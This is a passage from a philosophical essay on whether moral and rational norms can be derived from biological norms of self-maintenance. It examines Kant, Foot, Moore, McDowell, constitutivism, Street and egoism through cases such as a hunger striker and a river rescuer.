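3. Continuing to exist is an end that living agents have by nature, and reason alone does not require it of them.
4. If a demand binds an agent only because of an end the agent has by nature, the demand is conditional, even if every agent has that end.
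5. So norms of self-maintenance are conditional (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Conditional demands, together with facts about nature, never imply an unconditional demand.
7. So no moral demand follows from norms of self-maintenance (from 1, 5 and 6).

Someone who wants to derive morality from biological norms has fewer ways to object than the list of premises suggests. Denying premise 2 would mean giving up their own theory. Denying premise 3 means saying that reason requires us to want to live. Kant comes close to agreeing, since he thinks preserving one's life is a duty, but then the requirement gets its authority from reason, and biology only supplies something for it to apply to. Denying premise 6 brings back Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and denying premise 1 means deriving something weaker than what Kant meant by morality.

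A defender who wants moral norms to keep their full authority must deny the remaining premise, premise 4, and hold that some natural end is so basic to being an agent that a demand based on it is unconditional.

Premise 4 looks plausible for most ends. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man with a desire for revenge that no treatment can remove. He still has no obligation to take steps toward revenge. The defender can answer that the man could have been an agent without wanting revenge, whereas an organism that stopped maintaining itself would soon die and could no longer want anything. This difference is real, and some philosophers argue from it that agency itself commits us to certain norms. But it probably would not have persuaded Kant, who wrote that the aim of happiness belongs to a human being's "essence" (4:416) and still denied that it could ground a command.

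### Why a law from inside can still be foreign

The word "autonomy" makes the biological program sound closer to Kant than it is. Biological autonomy is a living system's capacity to produce and regulate the conditions of its own existence, and a bacterium has it. Kantian autonomy is the will's capacity to be governed by its own rational law. Obeying a survival norm does not by itself make an organism autonomous in Kant's sense, even though nobody outside the organism imposes that norm.

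Kant would call a demand grounded in survival heteronomous, meaning that the will takes its law from something other than itself (4:433). Heteronomous demands have the form "I ought to do something because I will something else" (4:441), whether the "something else" comes from another person's command or from one's own bodily needs. When an object attracts us because of our natural constitution, "it is really nature that would give the law" (4:444). Kant calls such an impulse alien even though it works through the subject's own nature.

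Kant's list of heteronomous theories confirms that, for him, a moral principle can be heteronomous even when its source lies within the agent. The list includes theories that base morality on the will of God, but also theories that base it on the agent's happiness, feelings or perfection (4:441–443). In the second *Critique* he even classifies some of these theories as "internal" (5:40).

The starving man's hunger is his own in that his metabolism produces it, but he did not arrive at it by reasoning. If he found out that hunger had made him judge the mouldy bread to be safe, he would stop trusting the judgment, even though the hunger was his. Kant similarly holds that any subject who knew that something else was steering its reason would attribute its judgments to an impulse and not to reason (4:448). A law is the agent's own in this sense only if the agent can accept it on the basis of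 reasons. A process inside the body can produce a demand without meeting that condition.

Bagnoli (2025), in *Kant's Empowering Conception of Hybrid agency*, defends this part of Kant's view. She argues that treating rational norms as derived from human nature undermines reason's autonomy and cancels its authority. For example, if someone asked whether to reason as human beings naturally do, citing human nature again would not help them decide.

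But Bagnoli denies that reason and animal nature work separately. In human beings, she argues, even drives such as self-preservation take shape within practices that have standards of right and wrong. Someone keeping a religious fast, for example, treats hunger as something to govern. Bagnoli also relies on what Kant scholars call the incorporation thesis, which holds that a desire is only a possible ground for choice. Hunger leads a rational agent to eat only if he takes it as a reason to eat.

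This makes "alien" seem too strong a word for hunger. A man who eats because he is hungry is acting, not simply being moved by his hunger. But this does little to help derive rational and moral norms from self-maintenance. If hunger has authority only once the man takes it as a reason, we still need to explain what makes it a good reason, and the biology of hunger does not explain that.

### Kant's own appeal to nature

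Kant warns his readers not to derive duty from human nature, but three pages earlier he seems to do so himself. He describes a man in despair who considers suicide. The man's maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when living longer threatens more misery than pleasure (4:421–422). Kant argues that this maxim could not be a universal law of nature, because the purpose of self-love is to further life, and a nature in which the same feeling destroyed life would contradict itself.

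The contradiction is hard to find. The same sensitivity to temperature moves a lizard into the sun in the morning and out of it at noon. Self-love could likewise preserve a life while it is worth living and end it when it is not. This would be contradictory only if self-love had to further life in all circumstances, which the idea of a universal law alone does not imply. Kant has to assume that always furthering life is the natural purpose of self-love, so here, at least, his moral norm depends on something very like a biological one.

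Kant's case against suicide may not depend much on the purpose of self-love. A few pages later he gives a second argument that doesn't mention it: a person who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses a person merely as a means to keeping that condition bearable (4:429). As Allen Wood points out in the notes to his translation of Kant, the later *Metaphysics of Morals* also bases the duty not to kill oneself on the humanity in one's own person (6:422–423). The second argument has problems too, though they don't concern biology. Someone ending unbearable pain, for example, could say that he is acting for his own sake.

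In *Kantian Naturalism*, Elizondo discusses other appeals to nature, passages in the *Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant argues that an act is wrong because it is unnatural. Elizondo admits that this seems to make nature the moral authority in place of reason, and thinks Kant's argument against non-procreative sex cannot be saved. Kant's argument against gluttony and drunkenness is better. He condemns them because someone who is stuffed or drunk cannot use his powers intelligently (6:427), not because they fail to nourish the body. He even seems willing to allow drinking that borders on intoxication, since it enlivens conversation (6:428).

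Elizondo explains this by distinguishing two concepts of human nature. The theoretical concept belongs to biology, and under it the purpose of human organs may well be survival and reproduction. The practical concept treats a human being as a whole whose parts serve reason. Someone using the practical concept asks how eating or speaking helps people live rationally, just as a biologist asks how a peacock's tail helps the peacock reproduce. We learn from experience which powers people have and how those powers affect their thinking, but we already know from moral philosophy what the powers are for.

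On this reading, the step from "unnatural" to "wrong" is easy because reason already sets the standard for what counts as natural. Elizondo presents the reading as what Kant could and should have said, and concedes that Kant never draws the distinction explicitly. If the reading succeeds, it makes Kant consistent but doesn't help the derivation, which has to get norms of reason from norms of the body, not the reverse. It would also change the argument about suicide, because the purpose of self-love would be to keep a rational life going, and it is unclear what that purpose requires of someone who is about to lose his reason. Kant left open the case of a man who was bitten by a mad dog and killed himself so that he would not harm others in his madness (6:423–424).

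### If nobody makes the moral law

The charge of heteronomy seems to assume that agents give themselves the moral law, which is how most readers have understood Kant. This idea is awkward because someone who makes a law can usually repeal it. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, defends a different reading that she and Marcus Willaschek proposed in 2019. They argue that Kant saw the supreme principle of morality, which they call the Moral Law, as an a priori principle of the will, meaning that it belongs to practical reason as such and nobody legislates it. In their view, the will instead legislates substantive moral laws that rest on the Moral Law, such as the requirement to promote other people's happiness.

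The textual dispute is partly about what Kant means by "the moral law" when he describes a person who fulfills his duties as legislative with regard to it (4:440). The singular noun suggests the supreme principle. Kleingeld replies that the phrase can refer to moral laws in general. Similarly, a police officer who tells a driver to obey the law may have several traffic laws in mind.

If Kleingeld and Willaschek are right, part of the objection still holds. A rule to preserve one's life could be the will's own law, but only because it passed the test of the Moral Law, not because the body tends toward self-preservation. But the objection cannot be that survival norms lack authority because the agent did not author them, since on their reading the agent did not author the Moral Law either. A defender of biological norms can then ask why a principle that rational beings find in their constitution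 should have authority when an end that living beings find in theirs does not.

Kant could reply that anyone who asks why reason has authority is already asking for a reason, and so relies on reason in asking. By contrast, a person can ask whether to go on living without assuming that he should. This reply is stronger than saying that the Moral Law holds for every being with a will of the relevant kind, whereas survival concerns only beings that can die. Kant's discussion of happiness shows that he did not think an end's being universal among human beings was enough to make its demands unconditional.

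This answer has a gap, and Kleingeld's own evidence widens it. She argues that Kant thought people could reason and act for reasons without the Moral Law. In lectures from the time of the *Groundwork*, he said that human beings without freedom could do by reason what animals do by instinct. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:26), he allowed that the most reasonable being in the world might have no awareness of the Moral Law. If so, asking for a reason does not commit anyone to morality.

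Even if self-maintenance explained how creatures come to reason well, it might still leave morality unexplained, because a creature could plan its own survival brilliantly and recognize no moral demand. Disagreement among Kant scholars does not affect this point much. Kleingeld points out that John Rawls and Allen Wood, who disagree about much else, both take Kant's supreme principle of morality to come from the nature of reason.

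### Doing without the unconditional "ought"

The best naturalist reply is to reject premise 1 and deny that any "ought" is unconditional. A theory of norms then doesn't have to explain Kant's "ought", just as chemistry doesn't have to explain phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things released.

Kant left room for this reply. He admits that no example could establish a categorical imperative, because a hidden fear of disgrace may be behind any honest act (4:419). After stating the imperative, he says that he has not yet proved there is one (4:425). His analysis applies to anyone who takes morality to be real and not a "chimerical idea" (4:445), which is what the naturalist disputes. He tries to prove it in the last part of the book, but he relies there on a claim few naturalists would grant, that human beings belong to a "world of understanding" as well as to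 the world their senses reveal (4:451–453).

Philippa Foot gave a well-known version of the reply in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Rules of etiquette are also stated without an "if". They apply even to people who have no interest in manners, yet nobody concludes that etiquette gives every rational being a reason to act. Foot suggested that morality might be similar. The rule against theft applies to the starving man whatever he wants, but he has a reason to obey it only if he cares about something it protects, such as the child. Foot did not think this would make people abandon morality easily. She noted that the people of Leningrad did not regard their devotion to the city during the German siege as something they merely happened to have.

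One obvious drawback is that, if the man cares about neither the child nor justice, we can call him cruel but cannot say he is reasoning badly when he takes the bread. Many philosophers are willing to accept this.

A naturalist who denies that moral demands are unconditional will find it hard to avoid denying the same of rational demands. If every "ought" is conditional, then people ought to follow the evidence only if they want something that following it would bring. The naturalist could then say only that Kant ought to give up the categorical imperative if he cares about the truth. The requirement to take the means to one's ends or else give up the ends is a further difficulty, because it does not depend on having any particular end. Plenty of smokers sincerely mean to quit and still buy another packet. A naturalist could deny that they violate a requirement by saying that people who never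 take the means do not really have the end, but it is more natural to say that the smokers are failing at something. If the naturalist agrees, at least one requirement of reason is unconditional, and the naturalist needs to explain why there are no others.

The reply also creates a problem for the biological program that it doesn't create for Foot. If reasons depend on what people care about, survival has no special authority, because people can care about other things more. During the siege of Leningrad, several scientists at the city's institute of plant breeding starved to death while looking after a collection of edible seeds that they wanted to save for future crops. By the naturalist's own standard, they had good reason not to eat the seeds, because they valued something more than staying alive.

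## Whether an agent can reject the norms of its own life

The Leningrad scientists starved because eating would have destroyed something they valued, whereas a hunger striker refuses food as a means to his end. Suppose a prisoner stops eating to make the government try other prisoners it has held for years without charge. He drinks water and takes salt and vitamins so that the strike will last long enough to embarrass the government, though he knows it will probably kill him. (The ten Irish prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lasted between 46 and 73 days.) Kant would say that the demand to eat was always conditional. But someone who rejects Kant's view can also doubt that this man's biological needs determine what he should do.

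### Need, reason and malfunction

The hunger striker's body needs food. In the terms of the simulated cell, he is in the precarious region, because he will die unless his food supply changes. A doctor can tell this from his weight and blood tests, and the striker's opinions about the government don't change it.

Whether the striker has reason to eat depends on whether the strike is likely to work, how much a trial matters, and who else relies on him. The answer is not in the doctor's chart, since two strikers with identical charts could have different reasons, for instance if only one has small children at home.

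Barandiaran's account seems to count the hunger striker's refusal to eat as a malfunction, because his deliberation works against what his body needs. That would put him in the same class as rats that may starve beside a full dish because of damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite. Something has gone wrong in those rats, but the striker would like to eat and holds back for a reason he can explain.

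A defender can answer by judging a capacity by what it generally does. Levy (2009) argues that a slow deer is defective even if, on one occasion, a swift deer runs into a trap and the slow one doesn't. The capacity to resist hunger for a reason generally serves people well, as when farmers save seed corn through a bad winter. This capacity is working in the hunger striker, so his refusal to eat need not be a malfunction.

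That still doesn't settle whether he should eat. A man with healthy self-control can persist in a foolish hunger strike. And if a tumor had destroyed his appetite on the day the strike began, he might still have had a good reason not to eat, despite the malfunction.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore thought that no biological fact could settle by definition what is good. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing that fits it is good. A hunger striker who understands the word "good" can ask about a bowl of soup, "This keeps me alive, but is it good?" If "good" just meant "keeps me alive", that question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

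In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the next chapter, Moore applies the argument to health, which seems to be good by nature. He thinks science can define health only as an organism's normal state or the state that helps it survive. Whether health in that sense is good remains an open question, since the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was not normal. "Health is good" sounds obvious because we ordinarily use "healthy" as praise, which the scientific definition leaves out. Canguilhem defines health as the capacity to live by more than one norm. His definition doesn't equate health with the normal, but Moore could still ask whether that capacity is good.

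Moore says the same about whatever is necessary for life. Nature determines what we need to stay alive, but not whether staying alive is the highest good. He suggests that perhaps life is worth living only because it enables us to study metaphysics. Later, *Naturalistic Ethics* discusses Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, who held that we call conduct good when it promotes life. Spencer admitted that this assumes life is worth living, and he thought it was worth living only if it brought more pleasure than pain. So even Spencer needed a premise about value to get from survival to goodness, much like the one Corti found missing from the argument about hearts.

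Philosophers have never agreed on how much the open question proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reviews the main objections. One is that Moore begs the question, because a naturalist who defines "good" will deny that the question is open. Another is that a correct definition can be far from obvious. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, compares this to a long mathematical derivation, whose last line may look nothing like the equivalent first line. The most influential objection is that two concepts can refer to the same property, as with heat and molecular motion, or water and H2O.

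Moore's defenders reply that "water" always meant whatever stuff fills the lakes and rivers, which left chemistry to discover what that stuff is, whereas the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar for science to discover. This reply may be too quick, but the comparison shows what the biological program would need. People who doubted that water was H2O stopped doubting once chemists explained the evidence. The striker may believe his doctor's full explanation of starvation and find his question just as open. Moore has not proved that goodness and the promotion of life are different properties, but anyone who thinks they are the same has to give evidence, and more physiology doesn't seem to be the right kind.

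### The wolf that can think

Moore quotes a dialogue, traditionally credited to the Greek satirist Lucian, in which a speaker imagines a god giving lions and bears human intelligence. The speaker says they would stop living in deserts and eating one another, and would build temples. John McDowell's *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) uses a similar idea, but to show what biology cannot settle.

Wolves hunt in packs, and the hunt succeeds only if enough of them cooperate. On Foot's later view, as Levy explains it, a wolf that takes its share of the meat without helping is defective even if it never suffers as a result. McDowell supposes that a wolf acquires reason. It can now consider staying out of the hunt and ask why it should take part. If we tell it that wolves need to cooperate, it can agree and still point out that tonight's hunt will succeed without its help.

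Part of the difficulty is logical. "Wolves hunt in packs" is true even though some wolves live alone, so a truth about what wolves need does not imply anything about what a particular wolf needs. Closing that gap would not be enough, because the hunger striker's own body needs food and he can still ask whether to eat. McDowell concludes that once an animal can reason, the nature of its species loses "a previously unquestionable authority" over its behavior. He does not conclude that a wolf that could reason should stop helping with the hunt. It might have excellent reasons to help, but it would need more than a description of wolves to find them.

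Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, argue that this objection confuses a reason for acting with an explanation of why something is a reason. They defend Foot's *Natural Goodness*, in which she gave up her earlier view that morality is a system of hypothetical imperatives and based good practical reasoning on how human beings live. If I ask why I should thank someone, and you answer that she helped me get a job, you have given me a reason to thank her. If I then ask what makes it a reason, I am asking for a philosophical theory, and facts about human life may be part of that theory without being among my reasons for thanking her. On this view, nobody has to care about being a good wolf, or a good human being, to have reason to do what a good one does.

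Hlobil and Nieswandt add that we cannot always need a further reason. Mathematicians, for example, draw valid inferences without first proving that their way of inferring is valid. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise saying that the conclusion follows from all of those. A wolf that admits it has a conclusive reason to hunt, and still asks why it should, risks the same regress.

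This is a good answer to anyone who demands a reason to follow reasons. But it assumes that facts about the species determine what counts as a reason, and the striker can dispute that without making this demand. If survival set the standard of good reasoning, his concern for the other prisoners would not be a reason to fast at all. He can reply that it plainly is one, and that the theory omits it. Hlobil and Nieswandt themselves say that we must already know something about good practical reasoning to pick out flourishing human beings to study. So a biologist could not settle the argument with the striker by observing how human beings live.

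Other responses to McDowell are more conciliatory. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, thinks that his objections clarify what we can defensibly take from Foot but do not justify rejecting her view. Fisher (2016), in *Natural and Ethical Normativity*, argues that ethical norms are based on the natural norms of organisms but are not reducible to them, because human beings transform those norms by shaping themselves. This account fits the striker's case better than a survival norm does. But biology alone then no longer determines the content of the norm, so we would need to know what makes some ways of shaping oneself better than others.

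### An activity nobody can quit

A bolder reply is that an agent cannot reject some norms because they are part of what makes it an agent. Foot thought that the question "Why should I do what is rational?" has no answer because it asks for a reason "where reasons must a priori come to an end", as Voorhoeve quotes her in *The Grammar of Goodness*. The argument from inescapability is meant to explain why reasons end there.

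The rules of chess have no hold on someone who gets up and leaves the table. The argument is that acting resembles chess except that nobody can leave:

1. Some activities have standards that apply to everyone engaged in them, because of what those activities are.
2. Acting for reasons is one of these activities. Its standards include taking the means to one's ends or giving up the ends.
3. Nobody can decide to quit acting without acting, because deciding is something agents do for reasons.
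4. If an agent cannot quit an activity, its standards bind that agent whatever else the agent wants.
5. So the standards of acting bind every agent, whatever that agent wants.

Philosophers call this approach constitutivism. Korsgaard, one of its leading defenders, thinks that a person makes herself into a unified agent by acting. A defender of biological norms would like to make the same argument with "living" in place of "acting". That would supply the unconditional demand that the reply to Kant needed.

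David Enoch argued against constitutivism in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that does things very similar to actions but lacks the aim that constitutivists consider essential to acting. If we tell it that it is not an agent, it can answer that it is happy being a shmagent. Enoch argues that showing which standards come with an activity does not show that anyone has reason to engage in it rather than in something slightly different. If constitutivists respond that we have reason to be agents, they are relying on a claim about reasons, which is the kind of claim they set out to explain.

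The usual reply is that asking for a reason to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. Someone who means to weigh the answer and act on it is doing what agents do, and a real shmagent would not ask. This seems to show that nobody can raise the question from outside agency, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day cannot leave the game, but he still has no reason to protect his king.

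The prisoner finds chess pointless because he would rather do other things, which is a reason from outside the game. The constitutivist can point out that no one has reasons from outside agency by which to judge agency, so its standards have no competitors. But those standards might still have no authority, and a skeptic can use them to argue that they don't support themselves, much as a lawyer can use a witness's testimony to discredit the witness.

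Two later papers rely less on step 4. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, a creature that feels pain has reason to take its hand off a hot stove, without needing a reason to be a creature that feels pain. Matthew Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) maintains that both sides are wrong about where the standards of agency get their authority, which some constitutivists had attributed to inescapability. These replies may well save constitutivism, but they make it less useful to the biological program. If the standards of action don't get their authority from inescapability, then proving that life is inescapable would not give authority to the standards of life.

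### Quitting life

Life does not seem to be inescapable in a way that commits an agent to preserving it. A hunger striker has to be alive to ask whether he should eat, but a person can need something in order to act without being committed to preserving it, as a demolition crew needs a standing building in order to tear it down.

Death ends agency as well as life, so in one sense the striker can escape both. But the standards of action govern how an agent acts while it is acting, and do not require anyone to go on acting forever, whereas a norm of self-maintenance requires that living continue. The striker can therefore meet every standard of action while he starves. For example, he takes salt and water because the strike needs time to work, which is a good choice of means. If he secretly ate at night while still intending to fast, he would satisfy the norm of survival and violate a norm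 of action.

A defender could limit the claim to norms that apply only while a person lives. For example, as long as the hunger striker is alive, his liver ought to keep supplying his brain with ketones, and he cannot make it stop by changing his mind. But he cannot choose to comply with that norm either, since it concerns his liver and not his choices. He could act on the norm that he ought to eat, but he can also reject it.

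Another possibility is to widen the self beyond the organism. The striker may feel that he couldn't live with himself if he abandoned the others, so perhaps he is maintaining himself as a loyal comrade, though not as an organism. This could be a fair description of his motives, but in the same sense a gangster who dies avenging an insult maintains himself as a man nobody insults. The derivation also started from the fact that a system needs certain conditions to continue existing, and that fact doesn't support a norm that a person can meet by ceasing to exist.

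### Street's alternative

Sharon Street agrees that some requirements come with an activity, but the activity she has in mind is valuing, and its requirements are few. On her view, a creature has reasons only from the standpoint of what it already values. A claim about its reasons is true if it follows from those values together with the facts. If the striker said he valued the trial above everything and believed that fasting was the only way to get it, but saw no reason at all to fast, he would not really value the trial as he claimed. Valuing something includes seeing some reason to do what one believes is necessary to get it, but this requirement doesn't determine what anyone should value.

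Evolution explains where our values started. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street lists some widely shared human judgments, beginning with the judgment that if something would promote one's survival, that counts in its favor. Creatures inclined to think this would have left more descendants than any that thought the opposite. Street poses a dilemma for realists, who believe that some things are valuable independently of what anyone values. If natural selection had nothing to do with truths about independent value, our values could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. If realists say instead that selection favored creatures that grasped the truths, they need evidence, and there is a simpler explanation. Valuing survival led our ancestors to do things that kept them alive, whether or not survival had any independent value.

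Enoch, a realist, has replied that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection for creatures that valued survival would have pushed their values roughly toward the truth, and the match between the two is no coincidence. Those who side with Street object that he is relying on one of the judgments whose reliability is in question. Even if the reply works, it doesn't help derive norms from biology, because it assumes that survival is good.

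On Street's view, survival is important among human values but has no special authority. The striker probably inherited a strong inclination to value his life, and he has to weigh his life against the other things he values. He can also be wrong about his reasons. If the government agreed to the trial this morning and nobody has told him, his own values already imply that he should eat.

The view limits how far we can criticize people whose values are consistent. Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who values torturing others for fun and whose other values, on full reflection, give him no reason to stop. She accepts that he would have no reason to stop, though the rest of us would have strong reasons to stop him. We should expect this result if reasons begin with what creatures value, though some philosophers think it refutes the view. An appeal to self-maintenance would not avoid the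 result, because Caligula can torture others and stay healthy.

### Whether naturalists can explain authority

Jurjako's recent defense of naturalism about reasons is close to Street's. He proposes that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they are disposed to do it on the basis of that fact, in conditions where they are rational. The rationality condition handles cases like Bernard Williams's example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to her, contains petrol. She would not want to drink it if she knew what was in the glass, so she has no reason to drink it.

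Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Jurjako prefers to ask what a person's rational self would *advise* the person to do, rather than what it would do itself. Suppose the striker learns of the government's decision and, dizzy after five weeks without food, reaches for a large dinner. A clear-headed, well-nourished version of him could eat it safely, but would advise him to start with small amounts under a doctor's care.

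Jurjako thinks this account makes the authority of reasons less mysterious than realism does. If truths about reasons were necessary and independent of us, like truths of mathematics, it would be puzzling that they fit the concerns of one contingent species so neatly, and even come with the right weights. If they depend on what we care about, the fit is unsurprising. His critic Yifan Sun objects that stopping the explanation at our concerns is just as arbitrary as stopping it at objective facts about value. Jurjako answers that he doesn't treat any particular desire as a fixed stopping point, since people can revise even their deepest desires on reflection.

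Enoch challenges the appeal to rational conditions. We normally trust well-informed people because they are better placed to detect something that was already there. If there are no independent facts about reasons to detect, it is unclear why it should matter what we would want if we were better informed. Jurjako replies that any account must distinguish seeming to have a reason from having one, and that ideal conditions can provide this distinction without independent facts. He compares reasons to color. Perhaps being green is just looking green to ordinary viewers in normal light. Someone who sees lettuce under a red lamp could then still be mistaken about its color.

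This defense is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word "rational." Attila Tanyi, another critic, asks whether a naturalist can use the word without explaining it in natural terms. Jurjako doesn't attempt that reduction. He says that biologists and cognitive scientists use the notion of rationality successfully without one, and that his naturalism only requires him to defer to the best science. He also regards instrumental rationality as already normative, because people can succeed or fail at it. That may be enough for a naturalist, but not for someone who wants to derive the norms of reason from self-maintenance, because the account starts from a norm of reason.

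Jurjako has even more difficulty establishing moral authority. Sun worries that moral reasons would lose their point if they did not bind people independently of what they care about. Jurjako suspects that moral practice would survive the discovery that they do not, since rules for living together are useful and most people will usually find it reasonable to follow them, though he accepts that some rational people will not. The jailer might be one of them, since he can understand exactly why the striker is fasting and reason flawlessly about his own career, yet see no reason to give anyone a trial.

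## Step four: from one organism's survival to obligations to others

So far the derivation has dealt with what is good or bad for a single living thing. The last step has to explain why one living thing's good should matter to another, as the striker's good should matter to his jailer.

Two cases, a parasite and a rescuer, make the attempts easier to compare. Some wasps lay their eggs inside a living caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from within. In some species, the larvae leave the vital organs until last, which keeps the caterpillar alive for as long as they need it. The rescuer is Lenny Skutnik, an office worker who was on his way home in January 1982 when an airliner crashed into the icy Potomac River in Washington. He saw a survivor lose her hold on a helicopter's rescue line, swam out and pulled her to the bank. He had never met her, and the water could easily have killed him.

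Most people don't blame the wasp, but they would blame a swindler who befriended lonely widows and lived off their savings until nothing was left. They also admire Skutnik, whether or not they think he had a duty to swim. A theory that derives morality from biological norms should explain why the swindler is different from the wasp, and why Skutnik did well to risk his life.

### Survival as the only end

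Ho (2017), in *A Defense of Egoism*, takes the most direct route. Egoism is the view that self-interest is the only standard of right action, and this dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, derives it from the nature of living things:

1. A living thing has an end of its own, which no rock or river has.
2. It has this end because it is alive, so nothing outside it can determine what the end is.
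3. Survival is the only end that does not depend on anything outside the living thing.
4. A living thing that can choose ought to pursue its end.
5. So the one basic thing a person ought to do is survive.

To support the second and third claims, Ho imagines a universe that contains only one organism. The organism belongs to no species, because there is nothing for it to resemble, but survival is already its end. Then a second organism appears beside it. Ho thinks it implausible that the first organism's end should change just because it has a neighbor. If it happens to help its neighbor once, we have no better grounds to say that it ought to have helped than to say that it ought to have eaten the neighbor.

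"Survival" here includes both staying alive and growing without any upper limit, so a rabbit that grew wings and found food faster would be doing better than any ordinary rabbit. Pleasure and meaningful work count too, because people who lack such things tend to lose the motivation to live.

The fourth claim crosses Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Ho does not argue for it, and only notes in a footnote that the argument assumes sympathy with the project of finding norms in the nature of life.

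The example of the lone organism also proves less than it seems to. A man alone on an empty planet has nobody to lie to, but it doesn't follow that he may lie to the crew when a ship lands. "Do not lie to anyone" could have applied to him all along, even though he had no occasion to follow it. Ho could reply that such a norm still doesn't come from the man's being alive. I think that is right, but it supports a different conclusion, that people might have obligations to one another that come from something other than being alive.

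Ho accepts that, on this argument, killing is generally wrong because killers tend to suffer trauma and retaliation. Ho also accepts that if people could survive only by eating one another, "kill and eat human beings" would become a plausible norm, though so would "look for a way to stop". Ho would say of the swindler that people who harm others usually harm themselves too, or act from an unhappiness they would do better to treat. This is true of only some swindlers, and even in those cases Ho's explanation of why the swindling is wrong leaves out the widows' losses.

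Skutnik's case is harder to accommodate. Ho approves of helping others when it serves one's own happiness, as when a woman pays for the treatment of a husband she loves. But Ho considers any real sacrifice a mistake, even a small one, such as an aspiring actor volunteering at a soup kitchen out of duty and resenting every hour. On this view, Skutnik acted badly unless he somehow stood to gain more than he risked.

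Ho replies to hard cases by pointing out that every moral theory has them. Utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most happiness overall, seems to permit killing one innocent person for organs that would save five, and philosophers still take it seriously. This is a fair complaint about how critics treat egoism. But a utilitarian surgeon counts the victim's death as a reason against killing, whereas an egoist counts it only if it somehow harms the killer.

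Egoism implies that the starving man should take the child's loaf unless guilt or retaliation would harm him more than the food would help him. This is again prudence in Kant's sense. Most defenders of biological norms want to explain why he should not take the loaf, so they either deny that survival is the only natural end or look for a further basis for obligation in the way people live.

### The good of a life form

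Foot and the philosopher Michael Thompson replace survival with flourishing as a member of a kind. Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) begins from the way we describe living things. A sentence like "wolves hunt in packs" allows for exceptions, even if they are the majority. A field guide can say that monarch caterpillars go through five stages and become butterflies, although more than nine in ten die before adulthood. Together, such sentences describe a life form, which is how a certain kind of organism lives. They also give us a standard for judging individuals. Oaks have deep roots, which hold them up and feed them, so an oak with shallow roots is defective.

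In *Natural Goodness*, Foot argues that we judge human character in the same way. Human beings live by cooperating, and much of what they need depends on being able to bind one another by promises. Someone who breaks promises whenever doing so benefits him therefore has a defect, as the oak does, even if he never suffers for it. The standard includes other people's good from the start because that good is part of how human beings live.

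This approach explains the rescuer better. The philosopher Peter Geach compared virtues to the stings of bees. A bee may die by stinging, but bees still need stings, and a person may die of courage, but human beings still need courage. Foot also discusses letters that prisoners of the Nazis wrote before their execution, including one from a farm boy who had refused to join the SS. She thinks these people gave up their happiness in one sense but not in another, because they could not have found happiness by complying.

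Critics doubt that life forms have any place in biology. Thompson answers that we cannot recognize anything as alive without them. When an amoeba divides, it reproduces, but when a horse's skin cell divides in much the same way, the horse is only maintaining itself. We cannot know which process we are looking at unless we know what kind of creature it is happening in. Ho objects that if two dividing cells are physically identical, then either both are reproducing or neither is. He adds that organisms lived for billions of years before anyone could apply the concept of a life form to them. The horse example may also prove less than Thompson wants, since we can tell what the skin cell is doing just from the rest of the horse's body.

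Life forms seem more useful for judging defects. "The human heart pumps blood" sets a standard that applies even to a baby whose heart has never pumped. Biologists make such judgments too. An account of the protein mesh that supports a pig's red blood cells would still be true if a disease deformed the mesh in nearly every pig. So thinking in terms of life forms is more than folklore, and biologists test their claims about a life form by observing organisms.

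It is less clear what makes one description of a life form correct and a rival wrong. The philosopher Tim Lewens raises this objection and suggests that we may be projecting life forms onto nature, much as Kant thought we do with purposes. Biologists can often settle the question for pigs by finding out what a part does in the animal's life, but human character is harder. People have shared food with strangers and raided their neighbors for as long as anyone can tell, and both habits have helped human groups live and reproduce.

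Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, tries to give Foot's view a scientific basis. She warns that everyday judgments about animals might be mistaken, just as everyday physics is mistaken in assuming that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. So she looks for the idea of flourishing in biology, and argues that organizational functions already depend on it.

Her argument starts from the panic attacks that keep themselves going. She says we must require functions to benefit the organism, or else these attacks would count as having one. Survival alone is not enough of a benefit, because a heart that beats irregularly may keep its owner alive and still be malfunctioning. We also cannot define doing well as being able to survive in a wide range of conditions, because a person who cannot breathe under water can still be doing well.

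Moosavi's best example is Laron syndrome, in which the body doesn't respond to growth hormone. People with the syndrome are very short and tend to be obese, but they have a normal lifespan and unusually low rates of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still regard their growth hormone receptors as malfunctioning. Moosavi concludes that whether an organism is maintaining itself *well* depends on what counts as flourishing for its kind, which includes growth and, in humans, acting for reasons.

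If this is correct, it reverses the derivation. Self-maintenance was supposed to explain an organism's good, but on Moosavi's account we must already know something about its good to say when it is maintaining itself properly. The example does not quite establish this, because people with Laron syndrome also have metabolic and neurological problems, and doctors may call the receptors defective partly because patients would rather not have the condition.

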